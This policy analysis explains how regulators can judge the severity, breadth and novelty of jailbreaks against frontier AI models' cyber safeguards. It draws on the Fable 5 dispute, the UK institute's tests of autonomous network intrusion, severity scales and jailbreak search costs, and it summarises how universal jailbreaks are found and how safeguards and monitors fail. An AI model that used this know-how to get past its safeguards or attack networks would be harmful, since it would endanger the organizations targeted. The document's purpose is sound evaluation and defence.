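Severity is the size of the harm a vulnerability makes possible, regardless of how likely anyone is to cause it. Analysts have to describe this harm as well as estimate its likelihood. A 2% chance that a jailbreak leads to an attack may be intolerable if the attack would close a hospital for a week, but if it would deface a few websites, the regulator can probably leave the matter to the developer.

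Suppose one jailbreak would cause $50 million of damage if used and has a 2% chance of use this month, and another would cause $1.25 million and has an 80% chance (invented numbers). Both have an expected loss of $1 million, but they call for different responses. For the first, the regulator should urgently find out whether anyone hostile has the technique, because the 2% could rise suddenly. The second is already likely to be used, so the regulator has little left to learn about its use, and the developer should block the technique without delay.

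The likelihood that a weakness will be used can change quickly while the weakness stays the same. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so familiar methods may well have caused more harm in total by being used more often.

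Severity also differs from the model's general capability. A very capable model can have a trivial jailbreak, such as one that reveals its developer's standing instructions, which Anthropic publishes anyway. A jailbreak can do no more harm than the model could do with every safeguard off. The analyst then has to show how much of that capability the jailbreak releases.

### Four claims about what a model did

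People often confuse four claims about AI hacking, each of which needs different evidence. An exploit, mentioned in the second row below, is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner never intended.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds a flaw | A real mistake in a program, which a person or tool has confirmed | Whether anyone could use the flaw |
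| The model demonstrates an exploit | Code that works against a test copy of the program | Whether an attacker could reach the real program, and get any further |
| The model breaks into a test system | A chain of steps through a simulated network to a set goal | Whether defenders would notice and stop it |
| The model breaks into a defended live system | Access to a real network whose staff were watching for intruders | How much damage would follow |

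Many flaws never lead to a break-in, because outsiders can't reach the faulty part of the program or because another protection stops the exploit. Even a working exploit may give an attacker control of only one unimportant machine. The attacker then has to find passwords and move to other machines without anyone noticing.

Some testers measure these abilities separately. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete exploit, but not whether it could have found the flaw. The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on a simulated network. TechInformed reports that they judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone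 directed it and gave it initial access. The institutes thus specified the kind of target, where the model started and how much help it had.

The fourth claim includes the word "defended" because breaking into a live system can require very little skill. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A model that logs in with a leaked password has still broken into the system, even though it has not found a flaw or written an exploit, so an analyst should report the method along with the result.

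Separating the claims clarifies the June dispute over Fable 5. Katie Moussouris and Anthropic both say that Amazon's technique found flaws and could also lead to a demonstration of an exploit, using known or planted flaws. Neither describes a break-in of any kind. The officials who told Fox Business that a workaround had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities implied at least the third claim.

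### Senator Warner's statement

On June 11, 2026, the day Andy Jassy spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Senator Mark Warner argued at a hearing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces what happened to this claim after the hearing. The last row of the table comes from the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

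| Speaker | Statement | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, June 11, relaying Rudd | Mythos "broke into" almost all classified systems within hours | A break-in, with no word on whether it was a test |
| The Economist, quoting Warner | The same words, without caveats | The same |
| Social media users | "NSA confirms a breach" | An outsider broke into live systems |
| Unnamed US official, June 23 | Mythos identified flaws in classified systems | The model found flaws |

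The Economist quoted Warner accurately. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, later said on X that it would be a mistake to take the words literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". He had used the quotation to convey how powerful Mythos was, and said that leaving out caveats had been a mistake.

Social media users made a different mistake by describing a test as an intrusion. Straight Arrow corrected this, saying that a government red team, a group that attacks its own organization to find weaknesses, had run Mythos against the government's networks. But it still took Warner's words to suggest that Mythos had broken into the systems much faster than people could have. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the official had claimed only that Mythos found flaws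 within hours, and that breaking in through a flaw may take much longer.

The official's account doesn't prove Warner wrong. Perhaps the model did break in and the official disclosed only part of the result, or perhaps Rudd or Warner used "broke into" loosely. A regulator would have only a second-hand remark and one anonymous source, and could not have much confidence in either. It would need to know how many systems the red team tested, what access the model had at the start and whether anyone tried to stop it. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the testers probably started the model inside, an advantage few foreign attackers have.

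Even on the most alarming reading, the statement was about what Mythos can do, not about a jailbreak. The NSA had access to Mythos as a vetted partner and presumably did not need to trick it into helping. The test could show how much harm a hostile group might do with all of Mythos's abilities, but not that Amazon's prompts extracted those abilities from Fable 5. An official who heard about the test and Amazon's prompts on the same Thursday could easily have combined them. It is not known whether anyone did so before Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed his letter the next day.

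Rudd's staff could have described such a test in four sentences (the details are invented): "We gave Mythos an ordinary user's access to copies of 20 classified systems. Within six hours it found serious flaws in 18. Our staff confirmed working exploits for five. Nobody was defending the systems." This is still alarming, and the systems' owners could use it to decide where to start.

### The UK institute's test of two OpenAI models

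The UK AI Security Institute reported a similarly striking result on December 1, 2026, but it also described the test conditions. It tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, which it had built with advice from the NCSC. In earlier simulations the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but this time it left none, so models had to find their own way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it.

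Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and a technical fault ended a twelfth. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, well below both medians.

A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty, so a perfect result doesn't mean the model never fails. The cost per attempt matters more to severity than the exact success rate, because it affects how many victims one attacker could afford to target. At $168 each, attempts on 60 companies would cost about $10,000. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude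 Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

The institute also described the limits of its test, which make the result look worse than a real attack in some respects and better in others.

| Test condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what users of the public version could do |
| No security team was watching | Overstates success against a well-run company |
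| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Overstates their ability to get in from outside |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | May understate what they could do with outside tools |
| The institute made no claim to have found the models' limits | Understates them, hence its phrase "a floor, not a ceiling" |

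The setup error matters most for the first step of an attack. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder who already had a foothold would. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which would show whether the models can also gain that foothold.

The warning about safeguards appears in the opening paragraphs of the institute's announcement and in the abstract of its paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so an aide who copied only the summary into a message would probably include it. Warner's sentence had no such warning to copy.

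The institute's evidence strongly supports the third claim but barely supports the fourth. It doesn't show whether the models could escape detection, keep their access or do real damage. Other evidence suggests that models could be weak at avoiding detection. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of small, separate tasks. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's evasion score was 52%, only slightly higher than Sol's 51%.

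Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. The institute, however, says its results support OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level by planning and carrying out a novel attack on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Both findings may be right, because "hardened" can describe anything from a network with good passwords and a careful design to one with a full-time security team. A regulator who reads the word in an assessment should ask which defenses the target had.

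An agency could use the December result as the upper limit on what a jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra could give a user. If the jailbreak removed all the safeguards, the user would have a tool that can compromise a fairly secure but unmonitored company network for a few hundred dollars. To describe the harm, the agency would also have to explain what an intruder could do next, such as stealing research, encrypting patient records or interfering with a water plant, and how long the victim would take to recover.

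### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

The software industry already has a standard system for grading ordinary flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above count as critical.

The base score depends on how hard the attack is and how much damage it can do. Difficulty covers whether the attacker can strike over the internet, needs an account first, or has to trick a user into clicking something. Damage covers three things: confidentiality (the attacker can read data), integrity (can change it) and availability (can stop the system working). Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a widely used Java logging component, scored 10.0 because an attacker could take over a server across the internet, without an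 account, by getting it to log one line of text.

The base score leaves out how likely attackers are to use the vulnerability, and FIRST warns people not to treat the score as a measure of risk. Organizations can adjust it when attackers have working exploit code or when the affected machine is especially important to its owner, but many look only at the base score.

CVSS suits jailbreaks poorly for other reasons. It grades damage to the faulty system and to systems connected with it. A jailbroken model loses no data and keeps running, so a scorer who looked only at the model might call the damage slight. The victims are companies elsewhere that nobody can yet identify. CVSS is also designed for faults that behave much the same way each time, while a jailbreak may work in 3 attempts out of 40. Finally, the base score doesn't account for what an attacker could do without the model. Log4Shell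 still scores 10.0 although every security scanner now looks for it. That score makes sense for someone with an unpatched server, but not for someone deciding whether a model that can find Log4Shell is dangerous.

### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and asked for criticism. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer assigns a level by grading the jailbreak on four axes.

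| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types it works on | One software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the known technique into a working attack | The user needs great skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
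| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The first axis, capability gain, corresponds to novelty, and the second to generality. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while the third axis, ease of weaponization, depends on how good the user has to be at prompting. Unreliable output reduces capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expert judgment that the model was meant to replace.

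The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the sum into a provisional level. The scorer may then use judgment to raise the level, but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer can't block the jailbreak soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others.

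Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because an attacker would gain nothing from it, even though the model would do the same thing and the flaw's CVSS base score would be the same.

The rule also shows what the two sides disagreed about in June. If other public models could do everything Amazon's technique got from Fable 5, as Anthropic maintains, the capability gain and the severity level were both zero. If the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, as officials told Fox Business, it would score high on at least the first two axes. Using the scale wouldn't have settled who was right, but it would have required officials to say which tasks the technique unlocked.

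Anthropic uses "severity" more broadly than CVSS does. Its rating includes discoverability, which mostly affects how likely someone is to use the technique, and reflects harm to victims mainly at the top of the capability-gain axis. A regulator who reads "CJS-2" therefore can't tell whether it describes a terrible attack that few people could carry out or a minor one that anybody could. The regulator should ask for the four separate scores and a sentence on what would happen to the victims.

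### Weaknesses of the scale

The companies drafting the scale have a stake in the scores. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Anthropic's partners. All of them develop or sell AI models, and a low score helps a developer keep its product on the market. Anthropic also published the zero-gain rule just after a dispute in which it argued that a jailbreak of its own model gave attackers nothing new.

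That doesn't make the rule wrong, since any sensible scale would have to consider what attackers can already do. The ban on lowering a score also works against the drafters' interests, because a developer can't reduce a high total by promising that the real risk is small. But the developer can still grade itself generously on each axis. The remedy is to have someone else do the grading, or at least repeat it.

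Adding the axis scores together can also rank a minor jailbreak above a dangerous one. In this invented example, each axis runs from 0 to 4. The first jailbreak produces a working attack on one control system used in power stations. It scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it works on a single flaw, 1 for ease of weaponization, and 0 for discoverability because a trusted finder is keeping it secret, for a total of 5. The second is a public trick that gives beginners slightly better help with many simple attacks. It scores 1, 3, 3 and 4 on the same axes, for a total of 11.

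Adding points makes some sense if each point stands for a multiple (say, three times as many targets or three times as many people able to use the technique). Adding points then multiplies the quantities behind them, which is roughly how one would calculate expected harm. A secret technique is less likely to cause harm this week than a public one, but it can become public in an afternoon. The discoverability score then jumps while the regulator is still working from the old total.

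Anthropic's rule on judgment partly deals with this, because it lets a scorer raise the level when a narrow technique produces a single dangerous output. But this works only if the scorer notices the danger and is willing to act on it, which is awkward if the scorer works for the developer. A fixed rule would be safer, for example that a top score for capability gain guarantees at least CJS-3 regardless of the scores on the other axes. Such a rule would also cause more false alarms about techniques that hardly anyone could use.

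*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had proposed a similar scheme, also with four axes, on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the released content is, including whether attackers could get it elsewhere. Depth, which has no counterpart among Anthropic's axes, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself.

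A jailbreak's depth matters because the four claims about hacking require different amounts of it. One answer may be enough to point out a flaw, but GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest route through Zero Energy took more than five hours. An attacker could not carry out an attack that long with a jailbreak that fails after a few exchanges, unless they kept restarting the jailbreak and carried the results over by hand.

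CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a total, so low scores on some can't mask a high score on another. It also proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce and assess each reported jailbreak themselves instead of relying on the developer's grade. That would address much of the concern about scorers who have a stake in the result, though the two agencies would need enough staff to do this within hours.

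## Generality: how much of a model's protection a vulnerability removes

A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer out of a model is a much smaller problem than one that unblocks everything the model can do in hacking, but an official may hear both described as "someone has bypassed the safeguards". The difference between them is generality, and an analyst has four things to check:

- *Harmful tasks.* Does the technique unblock one kind of request or many?
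- *Users and wordings.* Does it work for other people, on other accounts, when they phrase the request their own way?
- *Time.* Does it, or a close variant, still work after the developer's fix?
- *Other models.* Does it work on models from other companies?

A technique can be general in one sense but not in another. For example, it might unblock every hacking task on one model but stop working when the developer patches it a few days later.

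### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and the safety margin

Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual use includes developing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign use includes fixing known flaws. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop all prohibited and high-risk requests. The classifiers also block some low-risk and benign requests as a precaution, and these make up the safety margin. Someone who gets only these requests past the classifiers has broken a rule but is still some way from getting help with high-risk or prohibited work.

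Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only behavior in the margin, and narrow harmful if it unblocks one specific harmful behavior. The company expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones.

It puts Amazon's technique in the minor category, which is debatable. Amazon's concerns centered on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw can be exploited, according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams write such code routinely, and Anthropic stressed that other models could produce it too. But Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By that list, the technique seems to have gone slightly past the margin, which would make it a narrow harmful jailbreak, though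 it may be harmless in practice.

Testers also disagree about how much a technique must unblock to count as universal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines universal jailbreaks as those that succeed across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. As a first check, OpenAI asked its outside testers only for success on "multiple examples", and then ran longer tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as hacking. A technique that unblocked 8 of 20 hacking tasks would pass OpenAI's first check and fail FAR.AI's. Stating which tasks were tested and how many the technique unblocked is clearer than calling it universal or not universal.

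Even a universal jailbreak may achieve little if other safeguards stop it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks called CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. In OpenAI's first tests against the full safeguards, the same attack succeeded only 10% of the time.

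### Other users and other wordings

Whether a technique works may depend on who uses it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gives verified security professionals a more permissive version of its models, and it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same prompt could therefore succeed on a security researcher's account and fail on a suspected criminal's, so the assessment should state what kind of account the finder used.

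Skill matters more for finding a jailbreak than for copying one. FAR.AI found that, for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a low-effort attacker. But some of the successful techniques combined pieces that anyone could find on public forums and in code repositories in about 15 minutes. To see whether a technique still works when someone else copies it, a laboratory could give the written instructions to a person who has never seen it used and let them try their own requests on an ordinary account.

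### After a patch

A patch can stop one technique and leave close variants working. After OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.6's safeguards, the success rate of its best universal jailbreak fell from 10% to 0%, but that figure covers only that attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same family of models in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every one, even though OpenAI improved the system in response to its findings. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

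Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for Fable 5's new classifier also applies to a single technique. Anthropic adds that what the model may reveal in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Developers can rerun old jailbreaks on each new version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but they can't patch copies whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Other companies' models

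In July 2026 FAR.AI reported running the same automated attacks on four companies' models. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

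Differences in the models' capability explain little of these gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the effort a developer puts into its defenses matters far more.

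A jailbreak of one company's model is poor evidence about another's, so someone has to test the technique on both. The results affect what a restriction can achieve, because if the technique works on four companies' models and the regulator restricts only one, attackers can move to the other three.

### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

By December 2025 the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the time its experts needed to find them varied. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give.

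| System and type of misuse | Expert effort | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known weakness | UK AI Security Institute |
| Another leading model six months later, biological misuse | More than 7 hours, with a new technique | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5, hacking, spring 2026 | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, hacking, by July 2026 | Often "within hours", in every round | OpenAI |

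The GPT-5.5 jailbreak drew forbidden output for every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including requests spread over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Some of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for flaws and developed exploits on its own.

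The times in the table are not strictly comparable. When the institute tested GPT-5.6, its staff could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policy, and the classifiers' result for each attempt. An outside attacker has none of this information and would probably need much longer.

The type of misuse also matters. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute observes that misuse is harder to block when the same requests often have innocent purposes, as with hacking. Consistent with this, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases in tests on deliberately difficult examples.

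Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). An attacker with such a method needs computing power more than expertise.

Fable 5 may be the first exception to the institute's record. Its developer, Anthropic, said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of it, though Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

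### Why "a bypass exists" is weak evidence

A report should make an official more worried only if it is more likely to arrive when the danger is real than when it isn't. If nearly every model has some bypass, a report that one exists should make the official only slightly more worried.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 models, and 100 of them have a dangerous jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful hacking tasks. People report a jailbreak for each of those 100, but they also report one, usually minor, for 95% of the other 900 (855 models). An official who hears only that a model has a jailbreak knows that it is one of these 955. The chance that the model has a dangerous jailbreak was 10% before the report and is about 10.5% (100 out of 955) after it.

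Now suppose testers report that a technique succeeded on most of a varied list of harmful tasks. They might report this for 60% of the 100 dangerous models and, by mistake, for 2% of the 900 others. That makes 60 dangerous models and 18 others, so the chance that a model with such a report has a dangerous gap rises to 60 out of 78, or about 77%.

The same calculation can also be done with odds. The odds before the report are 1 to 9, and the official multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the danger is real than if it is not. For the bare claim the ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. For the result on the task list it is 0.6 divided by 0.02, or 30.

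The second result depends heavily on the 2%. If the testers count every answer the model was supposed to block, including harmless ones in the safety margin, they might wrongly report broad success for 20% of the safe models. The 77% would then fall to 25%. The list should therefore contain only clearly harmful tasks, and the testers should settle it before they start.

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only got past the model's refusals, which is possible with nearly all models and doesn't disable the separate classifiers. It added that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Someone would probably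 have claimed a jailbreak however good the safeguards were.

An official could fairly object that Amazon's chief executive doesn't tell the White House about every bypass. If Amazon reports only the ones its researchers find alarming, the report is itself evidence, and the ratio is higher than 1.05. But the researchers must then have had a reason for their alarm, such as the tasks the technique unblocked, and that reason would be much more useful to the official than the claim alone.

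### What failed searches show

Developers often cite unsuccessful attacks as evidence that a model is safe. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* failures a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, for example, that limit is about 1%.

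This offers less protection than it seems to, because if the true success rate were 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are also rarely independent. Suppose a team makes 2,000 attempts by trying 20 techniques 100 times each, and the safeguards either stop a technique every time or never do. The team has effectively run only 20 tests, so the upper limit on the chance that the next new technique works is about 15%, not 0.15%. Hours of testing are even harder to convert into a number of attempts. An expert who spends eight hours refining one idea may have made only one independent attempt, and a figure like "thousands of hours" can't go into the formula at all. Those hours are still some evidence of protection, because testers would probably have found a universal jailbreak that took most experts only an afternoon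 to find.

The kind of attack tested matters as well as the number of attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) made hundreds of thousands of attempts, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises for a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Another hundred thousand failures by fixed disguises would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether an attacker who adapts would succeed.

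FAR.AI's automated tools found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6, while the UK institute's experts had found them in every round of testing. Both results can be right, because the institute had inside access and OpenAI worked before the launch to block the jailbreaks the institute had found. But an official who saw only FAR.AI's result might have thought the model was much harder to break than it was for the institute. FAR.AI warns that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

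OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to what a regulator needs. Some of the attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI also used attackers that had played no part in the model's training, to test whether its resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

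### The demand that no jailbreak remain

In the talks after the June order, some officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had an interest in calling this unattainable, but others with less at stake agree. OpenAI, a competitor, thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks. The record of the UK institute, which sells no models, also supports this view.

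A developer could get closer to the goal by widening the safety margin, but the model would become less useful to legitimate users. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and the company admits that this inconveniences harmless users. A model that refused every request about software flaws would be of little use to the people who fix them, and an attacker could still try to disguise a request as something else.

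The demand makes more sense if officials feared that a narrow bypass was the first sign of a wide one. Amazon's researchers had the public model for about two days before the White House heard of their finding, and their report may have looked narrow only because their testing was narrow. A little more work might have shown that the same weakness in a classifier let through far worse requests. The UK institute had developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, so a narrow finding on Thursday could conceivably have become a universal one by Friday. Anthropic's own severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

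This is a good reason to find out quickly how far a technique extends, but a weak one for requiring that no jailbreak remain. If every narrow bypass soon led to a wide one, somebody would probably have found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June. Testers could also measure breadth directly by drawing 30 tasks at random from a long list of clearly harmful ones and trying the technique on each. Because the draw is random, the 3/*n* rule applies properly here. If the technique failed on all 30 tasks, it would probably work on less than about 10% of the list. A second team could spend the same day trying to extend the technique, since the random test covers only the version the testers were given.

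Officials eventually accepted less than some of them had reportedly demanded. Commerce lifted the controls while Anthropic was still telling customers to expect more jailbreaks.

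## Novelty: what an attacker gains that was not available before

Even a jailbreak that works on every task a tester tries may add little danger if attackers can already do those tasks with another model. People can mean three different things when they call a jailbreak new.

- *A new technique* is a way past the safeguards that nobody has described before.
- *A new capability* is something attackers can do now that they couldn't do without the jailbreak.
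- *News to the recipient* is a fact the official hadn't heard, however long other people have known it.

When a regulator considers a restriction, a vulnerability counts as novel only if it gives attackers a new capability, because nothing else adds to the harm they can do. An old technique can still give them one if it works on a much stronger model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny the Liberator's method was old, but that should reassure an official only once someone has checked what attackers can get from this particular model by using it.

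### A briefing that is new only to its reader

Suppose a cabinet secretary had received a briefing on June 11 with these three statements (the wording is invented).

| Statement in the briefing | What was already public |
|---|---|
| "Users can get around Fable 5's safeguards" | Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks |
| "AI models can find software flaws and write code that exploits them" | Models had been doing both since 2025, according to the security experts who later protested against the order |
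| "An AI model can attack a company's network from start to finish" | The UK AI Security Institute had reported in the spring that Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 |

The figures in the last row appeared in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), five weeks before the order. None of the three statements shows whether Fable 5 with a jailbreak could do more than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. But all three are true and alarming, and a secretary who heard them together for the first time could easily think something had changed the week of the order.

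An analyst can prevent this mistake by giving the date each fact became known and adding a sentence such as "We have not yet checked whether other models can do this."

### Comparing a jailbreak with the baseline

The baseline is whatever an attacker could use anyway, including other AI models, ordinary scanning software and published attack code. To measure novelty, a tester gives the same task to the jailbroken model and to the best alternatives, and reports the difference in results. The comparison is fair only if all of them get the same code, hints and number of attempts, and a user of the same skill. The tester should also use the version of each alternative that an attacker could get, usually one with its safeguards on.

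Anthropic measures the attacker's gain against a baseline of the tools available on the day of the assessment, so a statement about novelty needs a date. The jailbreak in its Log4Shell case, for example, scores high in 2021 and zero today.

A novelty assessment may also need an expiry date, because public models can catch up. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives OpenAI's figures for ExploitBench, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% and Claude Mythos Preview 74.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol also generated only about a third as many tokens (word fragments). No public model was that close in early June, but the government lifted its limits on GPT-5.6 in early July. A jailbreak that gave the public Mythos Preview's skills would therefore have been a large gain in June and perhaps a modest one by mid-July. The July gain could have been larger because OpenAI's safeguards block much of this work for ordinary users.

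### How hints change the result

How much help a tester gives the models can determine what a comparison seems to show. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview in April. Fort isolated the faulty code, explained what it did and asked each model to look for security problems. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

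Fort didn't claim that the cheap models could find and exploit the flaws on their own, although many readers took Fort's results as proof that Mythos was nothing special. Mythos had searched for the flaws itself. When the security company Semgrep gave other models the right files without Fort's hints, none of them found either flaw.

Fort gave six of the models both the faulty FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time. Those three models' results therefore don't show that they can tell faulty code from sound code. An attacker using them on a large program would have to sort through many false alarms, so a fair comparison should include some code without flaws.

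### Anthropic's retests

Anthropic said on June 12 that other public models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without a bypass. An attacker would therefore have needed less effort with those models than with Fable 5.

Anthropic said on June 30 that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Its claim that every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration was based on tests of eight models, five of them Anthropic's own, including the small and fairly old Haiku 4.5.

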